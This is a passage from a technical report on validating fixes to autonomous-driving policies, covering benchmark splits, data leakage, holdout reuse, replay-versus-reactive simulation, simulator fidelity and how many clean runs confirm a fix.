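Later public benchmarks mostly select or group scenes by situation. Guan and colleagues stress that a dataset becomes a planning benchmark only once it defines a scenario distribution, inputs, outputs, metrics and rules for comparison. Bench2Drive tests policies in closed loop in the CARLA simulator on 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of interaction. According to *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), NAVSIM scores a planned four-second path on real recorded scenes, after filtering out those that a vehicle could handle just by keeping its speed. The Waymo dataset WOD-E2E, whose log mining the previous section described, sorts its rare scenes into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists and debris.

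Equal numbers per type are convenient for diagnosis but don't reflect how often each type occurs on the road, so these benchmarks still need weights to estimate a road rate. They have still exposed weaknesses that averages hid. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) introduced separate test sets for routine and highly interactive driving and varied the behaviour of the other vehicles. It attributes much of the strong performance in earlier work to uniform test conditions. No planner it tested was at once safe, smooth and good at interacting with others. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found two planners with similar driving scores that differed substantially in route completion and in how often they broke traffic rules.

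### Splitting by drive, place and incident

Validation scenarios should not be near-copies of training scenes. Two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and a random split could put one in the training set and the other in the validation set. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model learns information about the validation set during training that it would not have in real use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating the data by place, time and features, and describes a method that finds near-duplicate images by comparing their short digital fingerprints.

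Keeping each drive entirely on one side of the split removes the most obvious duplicates between the two sides. Lu and colleagues went a little further and kept all of a vehicle's recordings from the same day together.

Different drives can still pass the same place, so training and test data can share locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed this overlap in two datasets used to test online mapping, in which a model draws the road layout from sensor data, and proposed splits with no shared locations. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same problem in the first version of NAVSIM, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split in which only 0.2% do, trained four planners on each version, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had used for training. Each planner's score runs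 from 0 to 100 and can drop to zero if the planned path leaves the road or causes a collision.

| Planner | Trained on original split | Trained on split by place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or other sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP's only input is the vehicle's own motion, so it cannot recognise places, and its drop roughly indicates how much comes from other differences between the training sets. The location of the losses is better evidence of memorisation. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at places that a training drive in the original split had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models also drew roads that no camera could see. The gap remained when Poh and colleagues removed the part of the training that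 rewards drawing maps, so the planners seem to memorise places even without that reward.

As a side effect, the new split raised Las Vegas's share of the test scenes from 33.5% to 55.6%. The two versions of Latent TransFuser differed by only 0.3 points when each ran on its own test set, because the two sets contained different driving. A developer who changes a split should therefore compare policies on the same scenes or reweight the strata.

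Löwens and colleagues dispute that planners depend on memorised locations. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop in its score on a later version of NAVSIM that includes artificially rendered views away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The two teams used different planners and tests, so both results could be right. A developer with plenty of logs can split them by place with little loss, which guards against the possibility that planners do depend on memorised locations.

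The validation set should still include some familiar places. A robotaxi that serves one city will mostly drive on streets from its training data, and it has a real advantage if it has learned their layout. Ordinary driving on those streets therefore belongs in an estimate of the road rate. But road workers can turn up on any street, so evidence that the road-worker fix works should include places that aren't in the training data.

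Generated families also need a split by incident. The road-worker family has 216 usable variants of a single event, and each differs from nine or ten others in just one detail, such as the light. If the developer randomly puts 80% of the variants into training, almost every test variant will have several of those near-duplicates in the training data. The whole family should go on one side of the split, together with any other recordings of the same worksite.

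### Why the trained-on failure cannot prove the fix

By the first section's approximation, a training step on scene x changes the loss on that same scene by

−η ‖∇L(x)‖²,

which is never positive. A small enough training step therefore lowers the loss on the failure it uses, or at worst leaves it unchanged, whatever it does to other scenes. A pass on that failure afterwards shows only that the training had its intended effect on one example, since a policy that had merely learned to brake at that junction would pass too.

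Developers should keep the original failure in the validation set even though the candidate policy trained on it. A candidate that fails this scene has not solved the problem, and the scene is a good regression test for later updates. Evidence that the fix works has to come from incidents not used in training, along with paired controls, which are copies of a scenario with the hazard removed.

This creates a conflict when failures are scarce. In the previous section's example, the developer knew of 11 road-worker failures. It could train on seven and reserve four, though this might weaken the fix. It could also reserve more of the real failures by adding simulated variants, and logs in which the vehicle or a human driver stopped correctly, to the training data. Generating 200 variants from each of four reserved incidents would test a wider range of conditions but would still provide only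 four independent examples of real failures.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Validation results influence a policy whenever engineers use them to choose training data, settings or a stopping point, as well as when they use them to choose between candidates. Suppose an engineer sees that a candidate fails three night scenarios, raises the weight of night driving in the training data, and tries again. The policy has now adapted to those three scenarios, although it never trained on them.

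Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can become in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each, and gave every record 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The attributes could not predict the label, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size in each. It then built a classifier from the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training set. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the holdout only to check individual attributes, but thousands of these checks had fitted the classifier to it.

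Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst requests a figure, such as a model's accuracy, the program computes it on both the training and holdout sets. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit on such responses. In the same experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

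The method is hard to apply to rare driving failures. At the experiment's threshold of 0.04, if a candidate passed every failure case it trained on and 97% of the reserved ones, the program would probably report 100%, and the 3% it failed would go unnoticed. A tighter threshold needs far more data. By the paper's main theorem, answering 100 questions to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 35 million independent holdout cases, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, but a set of 500 related scenarios is still far smaller than that.

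A simpler result in the same paper is more useful here. If everything the team has learned from a test set fits into k bits, the chance that the next result misleads the team is at most 2^k times what it would be on a fresh set. Suppose an inadequate candidate has a 1% chance of passing a sealed test set. Three pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most three bits, so an inadequate fourth candidate has at most a 2^3 × 1% = 8% chance of passing. After seven verdicts the bound is 128%, so it no longer limits the risk.

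Stopping at the first pass greatly reduces the risk of approving an inadequate candidate. A fourth attempt can then only follow three failures, so the chance that any of four inadequate candidates passes is at most 4%. This holds only if the team sees nothing except the pass/fail verdict, because a list of which scenarios failed in a 100-scenario test can reveal up to 100 bits of information.

When a candidate fails the final check, engineers will want to know why. They can examine the failed scenarios, move them to the development part of the set, and replace them with new incidents before the next check. Incidents that happen after the team has frozen the candidate are especially valuable because they cannot have influenced it. The team should collect encounters that went well along with the failures, to avoid the bias described earlier against the deployed policy.

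Public research has partial versions of these safeguards. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), researchers usually compare nuPlan planners on a validation set called Val14 and then on an online benchmark for the final test. Xu and colleagues withheld the last eight seconds of each test segment in WOD-E2E and included some cities only in the test set. Hiding the answers prevents teams from training on them, but a team that submits repeatedly to a leaderboard still learns from each score.

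A case study by Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, shows what can happen when a team relies on a small part of a benchmark. Wu compared a changed planner with a fixed reference on NAVSIM, using a score from 0 to 1:

| Records | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 | +0.0091 | 0.0007 to 0.0177 |
| First 2,048 | +0.0025 | −0.0003 to 0.0053 |
| All 12,146 | −0.0007 | −0.0025 to 0.0012 |

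The improvement looked statistically significant on the first 512 records but vanished on the full set, so a team that stopped at 512 would have reported a gain that did not hold up. Wu had finalized the planner before these runs, so the result may reflect an unrepresentative sample rather than overfitting through reuse.

Wu also screened 432 configurations of a related method, and none improved both halves of a validation set with both random seeds. The configuration with the best average changed 7 of 64 decisions with one seed and none with the other. Wu therefore recommends recording the data splits, the eligible versions and the rules for further testing before anyone looks at the results. A later test may confirm or reject the chosen candidate but not restart the selection.

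### When a test no longer exercises the old fault

A regression test can keep passing after it has stopped testing anything relevant. *How AI helps Keeping Scenario Tests Aligned With Their True Purpose*, a page by the testing-tool vendor Foretellix, gives the example of a test in which a car cuts in 10 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. After an update, the vehicle drives the same stretch at 80 km/h, and the other car changes lanes behind it. The test still passes, although no cut-in took place.

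The example is hypothetical and the vendor sells a remedy, but research supports the underlying concern. Lu and colleagues tested their policies in replayed traffic, where the other vehicles could not react. In 15 of 40 failures of the combined policy and 6 of 40 failures of MGAIL, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car because the car was no longer where the original vehicle had been. Changing the policy had changed the test, in this case by adding false failures. In the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2025/2026), Ali converted more than 32,000 simulated road scenarios for use in another simulator. The road shapes matched almost perfectly, but the pass and fail results differed substantially when other driving models ran the scenarios. A scenario that is hard for one policy may be easy for its successor for reasons unrelated to the fault.

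Some tests do not exercise the skill they are meant to measure. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's current camera images with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. It had no view of current traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras. With neither cameras nor stored data, it scored 72.9. In most of the scenes they examined where the planner stopped at a crosswalk or red light without camera images, the vehicle was already braking when the test began, and the planner continued braking. Replacing the camera images reduced performance far more on Bench2Drive, which runs in closed loop over longer routes. A road-worker test should therefore start while the vehicle is still travelling at normal speed, before its own motion indicates that it needs to stop.

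Engineers can protect against these problems by storing with each test a condition that a run must meet to count. For the road worker, the condition might be that the sign turns to STOP while the vehicle is 30 to 70 metres away and not yet braking. A run that doesn't meet the condition is neither a pass nor a failure. Excluding such runs can change the verdict. A candidate that fails 8 of 216 scenarios has a failure rate of 3.7%, but if 60 of the passes never met their conditions, the rate is 8 out of 156, or 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit from the earlier example. Foretellix proposes that engineers describe the purpose of a test in plain language and let an AI model judge whether each run achieved it. The company gives no error rates for this, so a measurable condition seems safer where engineers can write one.

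Engineers can also periodically rerun the old policy version that originally failed. If it now passes, something in the test has changed. They can't do this check once a new camera layout or map format prevents the old version from running, and the recorded images may then be useless for the new version too. In that case, they would have to recreate the scene in simulation or collect a new example. A rebuilt junction or a change in traffic law may require a new pass criterion, and the frequency weights need updating whenever the operating domain changes.

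This maintenance takes more work as the set grows. Ali studied 300 open-source deep learning projects and found that their test suites grew substantially over time. He also developed a method that groups stretches of road by their shape and how the vehicle behaves on them, then runs only a selection. It cut testing effort by up to 89% while keeping most of the scenarios that caused failures. That is good enough for daily checks during development but not before a release, because a scenario the method drops could be the only one that reproduces a known failure.

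## Running an old failure against a changed policy in simulation

A recording of a failure shows what happened while the old policy was driving. A candidate policy that behaves differently soon brings the vehicle to places and speeds that the recording doesn't contain. From then on, the simulator has to generate the policy's sensor inputs and the behavior of other road users. If it does this inaccurately, the candidate may pass in simulation but fail on the road (a false pass), or the reverse (a false fail).

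### How the recording and the candidate drift apart

In the invented road-worker log, the sign turns to STOP when the vehicle is 50 metres from its stopping point, and the deployed policy drives on at 11 m/s. Suppose a car is following 15 metres behind. The candidate policy takes one second to respond and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s²:

| Seconds after the sign turns | Recorded vehicle has travelled | Candidate's vehicle has travelled | Difference | Gap to the replayed car behind |
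|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 15 m |
| 1 | 11 m | 11 m | 0 m | 15 m |
| 2 | 22 m | 21 m | 1 m | 14 m |
| 3 | 33 m | 29 m | 4 m | 11 m |
| 4 | 44 m | 35 m | 9 m | 6 m |
| 5 | 55 m | 39 m | 16 m | Collision at 4.9 s |

For the first second, the log matches the candidate's situation exactly. After four seconds, the recorded images come from a point 6 metres before the stopping point, while the candidate's vehicle is still 15 metres from it and has slowed to 5 m/s. Just before five seconds, the replayed car drives into the back of the candidate's vehicle. A real driver who braked just as hard as the vehicle ahead, starting one second later, would have stopped 4 metres behind it.

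The log also ends too early. The deployed policy passed the stopping point after 4.5 seconds, so the front cameras may not show when the worker turned the sign back to SLOW. The pass criterion requires the vehicle to move off within 5 seconds of that change, so engineers have to invent a time for it. The replay also repeats the worker's recorded movements, so if the worker jumped back as the recorded vehicle went past, the same jump will appear in front of a vehicle that has almost stopped.

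Simulation methods fill in the missing part in different ways:

| Method | What the policy receives | How other road users move |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop scoring | Recorded frames | As recorded |
| Closed-loop replay | The scene as the simulator updates it | As recorded |
| Rule-based road users | The scene as the simulator updates it | By a fixed formula |
| Learned road users | The scene as the simulator updates it | By a trained model |
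| Neural reconstruction | Images rendered from a 3D copy of the recorded scene | By any of the methods above |
| Learned world model | Images that a network generates | As the network generates them, sometimes from a supplied layout |

### Scoring plans on recorded frames

Open-loop scoring runs the policy only on recorded frames. The tester compares the path the policy plans at each frame with the one a human drove, or checks the planned path for collisions and rule violations.

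In the road-worker log, the vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop, as calculated earlier. After 2.7 seconds the recorded vehicle is closer to the worker than that, so no plan can pass and every later frame produces a false fail. The earlier frames can produce a false pass, because a policy might plan at every frame to start braking one second later. Each plan would look acceptable, but the vehicle would never brake.

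Open-loop results often agree poorly with closed-loop results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between their closed-loop scores and two common open-loop measures, one of which was the average distance from the human's path. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.43 between open-loop and closed-loop measurements of how often vehicles at intersections came within one second of a collision. An update can therefore pass open-loop checks even though it makes the driving worse, as would have happened with some of the retrained PlanTF policies in *ContinualDrive*.

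### Replayed traffic in closed loop

In closed-loop replay, the policy controls the vehicle and receives an updated scene, often ten times a second, while all other road users still follow the log. *RealEngine* (2025) tested several driving agents with traffic that followed the log, and all of them scored lower in closed loop than in open loop.

The rear-end collision in the table is the most common false fail. *SimNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with replayed traffic and then with road users controlled by a trained network. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2, while side collisions rose from 4 to 9. Some of the 60 pointed to a real fault, because the planner was too passive and the replayed car behind ran into it. Ignoring all rear collisions would therefore hide evidence of faults like this, and of policies that brake hard for no reason. A tester could instead calculate whether an attentive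 driver behind could have stopped, and exclude the run if so.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use a vehicle's braking and acceleration abilities to construct only test cases in which a safe manoeuvre exists, so any crash is avoidable and counts against the autopilot. They also ran the four autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that doesn't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, and got significantly different results.

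Replay can also produce false passes. *SimNet* describes a planner that waited at an intersection until the car behind moved slightly, and then set off. In replay, the car behind always moved on time because the recorded vehicle had set off. With reactive traffic, the car behind waited for the planner's vehicle, so neither moved. A road-worker candidate could likewise pass the condition on moving off by copying a neighbouring car whose driver had seen the sign change.

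Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how badly replay can fail when the vehicle leaves the recorded path or speed. They built 2,636 scenarios from the nuPlan logs, each simulating eight seconds of driving. A planner proposed alternative drives, and the team used rules and manual checks to keep plausible ones that other road users could safely respond to. Replayed traffic hit the vehicle in 83% of the scenarios. The team had selected for conflict, so the rate in ordinary tests should be much lower. But 937 scenarios kept roughly to the recorded path and changed mainly the speed or timing, as a vehicle does when it brakes for a road worker.

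### Road users that follow rules

The simplest reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. In the nuPlan simulator, these vehicles start at their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the centre line of their lane, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes. In the road-worker test, the car behind would now brake.

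When a worksite closes the oncoming lane, real drivers cross into the open one, but an IDM vehicle would follow its lane's centre line through the cones. A candidate that ignored the sign might then avoid the head-on conflict the sign is meant to prevent, and a test that checked only for collisions would pass it. The basic formula also has no reaction delay, so the car behind may respond in time to harsh braking when a human driver would not.

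nuPlan doesn't make pedestrians and cyclists reactive, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. The road worker would therefore remain a replayed figure unless engineers wrote a script for the worker and the sign.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based vehicles with learned ones and scored the same drivers among both, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results on its harder test set:

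| Driver | Among rule-based vehicles | Among learned vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.34 | 73.41 |

The human drives took place in real traffic, so their low score among rule-based vehicles suggests that rule-based traffic creates false fails. Changing the traffic also reversed the order of the two planners. The human result supports using the learned vehicles, but a traffic model trained on human logs might also inflate the score of a planner trained to imitate such logs. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation-trained planners score 85–90 with replayed traffic, which they were also trained with, but have difficulty adapting to IDM vehicles.

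### Road users controlled by a trained model

A learned traffic model receives the map and the recent movements of everyone in the scene, predicts each road user's next movements, and repeats this as the scene develops. Zhang and colleagues tested six such models on their 2,636 scenarios and counted only collisions with the vehicle that were the simulated road user's fault. Replay produced 0.98 of these collisions per scenario, the four best models about 0.14, and the weakest 0.62. Even the best models would therefore cause about 14 potential false fails per 100 scenarios of this difficulty.

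Three of those models did far better when they also controlled the test vehicle, with only about 0.01 such collisions per scenario. A model that moves everyone can coordinate their paths, but it can't do that when an outside policy brakes the test vehicle. Many benchmarks of simulated traffic use this joint control and reward similarity to the log, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how the traffic will respond to a candidate policy. For example, CATK stayed closer to the recorded paths than its predecessor SMART, but did slightly worse in the reactive test. Zhang and colleagues also found that models generally reacted better when they updated their predictions more than once a second, because the updates took account of the vehicle's movements sooner.

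Learned models of road users might make room for any vehicle that pushes in, which would make an aggressive policy look safe and produce a false pass. These models also output only movements, so the road worker's sign still needs a script.

### Rebuilt and generated camera views

A policy that drives from camera images needs images of the scene from its new position. Neural reconstruction builds a 3D copy of the recorded scene and renders it from other viewpoints. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images.

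The road-worker candidate stays in its lane and only slows down, so the cameras that made the recording passed through every place it visits. This makes the static background fairly easy to rebuild. The worker and the other vehicles are harder to rebuild because they have moved by the time the candidate arrives, and the cameras may have seen them from only one side. *RECAST* (2026) ran one image-based planner in closed loop with several methods of drawing the other vehicles, and the planner's results changed with the method. A tester could easily blame the planner for a failure caused by a distorted vehicle.

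*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a false fail that better images removed. It ran a learned driving system three times in each of three settings: a real route, a standard simulator, and the same simulator with reconstructed camera views. The system never completed the scenario with the standard graphics but always did with the reconstructed views, which also brought its path closer to the one it drove on the real route. These results are preliminary.

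Cao and colleagues checked their rendering by giving a planner trained on real images the original frames and rendered copies of them. The planner's accuracy at labelling the road and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. The lost detail therefore mattered little on average, but it could matter a lot for a hand-held sign, which covers only a few pixels at 50 metres. A good policy may drive on if the rendering blurs the word STOP, and a policy that can't read the sign may stop anyway if the rendering surrounds the worker with strange shapes. A paired control, rendered in the same way but with the sign showing SLOW, would help reveal the second problem.

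Testers can also check a rebuilt scene by running the recorded drive through it. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into closed-loop tests, found 2,201 scenes in which the recorded drive scored above 90 out of 100. When the log records a failure, the recorded drive should fail in the rebuilt scene, and only for the known reason. If it also hits a kerb that the real car missed, the simulated kerb is probably in the wrong place.

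A learned world model generates the next images from earlier ones and the vehicle's movements. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that uses renderings of a reconstructed scene as a guide and fills in what the cameras did not capture. It can generate seven matching camera views for up to 45 seconds, and these can show situations that nobody recorded, such as rocks falling onto a mountain road.

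Objects in generated video can change or disappear. When Xiaomi tested whether its model could keep track of a given object, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 0.67 at the start to 0.31 after 20 time steps and 0.17 after 30. In a road-worker test, a sign that drifted from STOP to SLOW would invalidate the result, whether it was a pass or a fail. Crashes are another weak point because ordinary recordings contain few of them, so Xiaomi added simulated and generated crashes to its training data. A model trained without such examples might show a clear road where there should have been a collision, giving the policy a false pass.

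### Agreement between two kinds of simulation

Cao and colleagues developed pseudo-simulation to get some of the benefits of closed-loop testing from images rendered in advance. The planner first receives a real observation and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator, with IDM vehicles around the test vehicle, follows this path and calculates a score s₁ and an end point x̂. The planner then receives observations from a grid of positions around the point that the human driver had reached by then. The positions are 0.5 metres apart across the road and 5 metres apart along it. From each position xᵢ it plans another four seconds, which earn a score s₂ᵢ. The final score is

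s = s₁ · Σ wᵢ s₂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²).

The weights w are largest for positions close to where the planner's own path ended, and σ sets how quickly they fall with distance. In the road-worker example, the candidate has travelled 35 metres after four seconds, so observations near that point would count most, while those near the recorded vehicle's position, at 44 metres, would hardly count.

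Across the 83 planners, pseudo-simulation scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for the best method that used only the recorded observations. The corresponding R² values, which measure the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that each method accounts for, were 0.8 and 0.7. Pseudo-simulation used 244 recorded and 4,164 synthetic observations. It needed about 13 planner runs per scenario instead of 80, although preparing the images took one to two hours per scene.

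This correlation is good evidence that the method can rank planners of very different quality, since the 83 included some that simply kept a constant speed or acceleration. It is weaker evidence that the method can rank a deployed policy and a candidate whose scores differ by a point or two. The planners also received true object positions rather than images, so the correlation doesn't test the rendering. The reference was another simulator, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about agreement with real driving.

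The method's scoring ignores a rule violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, because the violation may have been justified or the label may be wrong. In a failure log, the recorded driver is the deployed policy rather than a human, so unless engineers turn off this exemption, the scoring could ignore the mistake they are trying to fix when the candidate policy repeats it.

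### Agreement with real driving

Luo and colleagues used real drives to correct simulated results. They took n real events, ran a simulated copy of each, and added k events that they ran only in simulation. Their estimate of average real performance is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ,

where F is a real measurement, G is the simulated measurement of the same event, G′ is a measurement from the extra simulations, and β is a coefficient fitted to the data. If the simulator always shows a metre too much clearance, the error appears in both G and G′ and cancels out. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

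1 − ρ² k/(k + n)

times the variance from the real events alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated measurements.

The team tested this with 138 real and 781 simulated events at intersections, and 75 real and 423 simulated events on curved roads. They measured how close the vehicle came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the lane centre. The correlations exceeded 0.9 and the variance fell by 70–83%. The team would have needed 807 real events to match the combined estimate's precision for the closest distance at intersections using real driving alone.

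These correlations may not hold for a candidate policy. All the drives used the same policy, and the simulator recreated real events, so the simulated vehicle probably stayed close to its recorded path. A candidate that brakes where the old policy drove on has no matching real event until someone drives it. If the correlation fell to 0.5, the same numbers of intersection events would cut the variance by only 21%. In the study's separate test on a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulated data barely helped. The method also estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues say rare, severe outcomes and known failures need separate tests.

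Xiaomi did compare versions of a policy, testing six in its world model and in real vehicles. It reports that the two tests put them in the same order for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. This is encouraging because late braking is close to the road-worker problem, but Xiaomi is evaluating its own product and doesn't say how many scenarios it used. It reports correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 without explaining the minus signs, which might mean that one score counted failures and the other measured good driving. The correlations are also very uncertain because they come from only six versions. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.99 for the size of the first.

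In robotics, a simulator's settings can strongly affect how well its results match real ones. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of nine navigation models, tested on a robot in a laboratory and in a simulated scan of that laboratory. The correlation between real and simulated success was 0.18, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in simulation. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

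Even a simulator that ranks policies correctly can get their failure rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) tested robot-arm policies in a simulated reconstruction of a workspace and on the real robot. Simulated and real results had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, and the order of the three policy types matched, but success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on the real robot. With an error of this size, a driving policy that really failed in 4% of road-worker encounters would appear to fail in at least 11%, and the developer would reject it for exceeding the hypothetical 5% limit.

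The simulated vehicle can also behave unrealistically. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real reversing turns at about 6 m/s. In simulation, peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and peak roll was about a tenth of the real value. Ordinary braking is much easier to simulate than a stunt, but a worksite may have loose gravel. A simulator that models the surface as clean tarmac could pass a candidate policy that would slide past the stopping point on gravel.

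### Testing the simulator and rerunning the deployed policy

A test harness is the code that prepares a test, runs it and computes the verdict. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, argue that developers should treat the harness as part of the system under test, because a fault in it can produce wrong verdicts without a crash or error message. Their examples come from video models rather than driving. They used 506 pairs of videos, with one video in each pair showing a physically possible event and the other an impossible one. A model passes if it rates the possible one as more plausible.

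Each pair ran under four fixed settings, which changed how much video the model used. Huo and colleagues classified the result by the number of correct verdicts, from four (a consistent pass) to none (a consistent fail), and treated a 2–2 split as inconclusive. They then changed the harness around V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, while the model and the videos stayed the same:

| Change to the harness | Accuracy by majority verdict | Tests whose class changed | Worse | Better |
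|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed a fault that averaged empty entries into the score | 48.3% to 48.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Changed how the score used earlier frames | 48.5% to 51.1% | 214 | 114 | 100 |

After the second change, accuracy rose even though correct majority verdicts fell from 228 to 226, because more tests had become inconclusive and the accuracy figure excluded them. In 43 of the 114 tests that got worse, the majority verdict stayed the same, so comparing one verdict per test would have missed them. Huo and colleagues examined only two changes to one system, after the fact, and haven't tested whether the extra detail helps developers make better decisions.

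The same approach could work for driving tests. A developer could run each road-worker scenario with replayed, rule-based and learned traffic, and with two rendering methods. A candidate that passes only when the car behind repeats its logged motion needs further investigation. The developer would also record the simulator, traffic model, renderer and checking software used for each result, and would not combine results from different versions.

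For the same reason, a simulator update requires a new run of the deployed policy. Suppose an update makes rendered signs sharper, and the developer has 216 road-worker scenarios:

| | Old simulator | Updated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 60 failures | 24 failures |
| Candidate policy | Not run | 18 failures |

If the developer compares the candidate with the stored result of 60 failures, the fix seems to remove 70% of them. When both policies run on the updated simulator, the fix removes only 25%, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from the simulator's clearer signs. The candidate may also fail cases that the old policy passed, which the totals would not show. The developer can find these cases only by running both policies on the same simulator version.

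Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of NumPy, a standard numerical library, can change scores on their benchmark. The safest routine is to rerun both the old and the changed policy for each comparison, with the same software and starting conditions, and to repeat the runs where the simulator or the policy behaves randomly.

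## How many passing runs it takes to confirm a fix

A failure case enters the validation set because a policy failed it once. That one failure is weak evidence of how often the policy would fail in the same scene. A policy that fails 20% of the time will pass a single rerun 80% of the time, even without a fix.

### Failures that disappear by themselves

This selection effect grows with the size of the set. Suppose a developer runs the deployed policy once in each of 1,000 scenarios. The policy has a 2% chance of failing in 900 of them and a 50% chance in the other 100. On average, this produces 18 failures from the first group and 50 from the second, and the developer saves all 68 as failure cases. If the developer then reruns the unchanged policy on those 68 cases, it will fail only about 25, so almost two thirds of the failures will disappear without any fix.

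Simulator updates already make it necessary to rerun the deployed policy alongside the candidate, and doing so also avoids this mistake. In this example, the candidate has to fail fewer than 25 times, not fewer than 68.

Unstable failures are common in simulation. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the built-in driver of the BeamNG simulator ten times in each of 1,000 randomly generated scenarios. The vehicle broke the lane-keeping requirement at least once in 669 scenarios, while a search that ran each scenario only once found 240 failures. The result also changed between runs in 669 scenarios, so the vehicle seems to have passed at least once in every scenario that it failed. The gap was similar for CARLA's built-in driver, at 611 failures against 203, but it is harder to explain because only 60 scenarios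 there changed result between runs.

### Counting clean runs

If a policy still fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an unchanged failure rate at the 5% level, the developer needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate of the deployed policy | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
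| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An unchanged policy that fails 20% of the time will pass 13 runs in a row 5.5% of the time and 14 in a row 4.4% of the time, so it takes at least 14 passing runs to bring the chance of a false confirmation below 5%.

The developer also has to estimate the deployed policy's failure rate. If that policy fails 2 of 10 reruns, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 2.5% to 56%. If the true rate is at the low end, the candidate would need about 120 clean runs instead of 14. Extra runs of the deployed policy can therefore be as useful as extra runs of the candidate.

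The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a series of clean runs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and approximating ln 0.05 as −3 and ln(1 − p) as −p gives the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and after 60 it is 5%, the hypothetical limit used earlier for dangerous road-worker encounters. The approximation is poor for very few runs. After five clean trials on a test track, the rule gives 60%, but the exact bound is 45%. Fourteen clean runs give an exact bound of 19%, enough to show an improvement on 20% but far from enough to show that the candidate meets the 5% limit.

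A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good candidates. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real improvement of a given size. A candidate that has cut the failure rate from 20% to 4% passes 14 runs in a row only 56% of the time, so the 14-run rule has a power of 56% for this improvement. More runs with a few permitted failures work much better:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that an unchanged policy (20%) qualifies | Chance that an improved policy (4%) qualifies |
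|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 4.8% | 99% |

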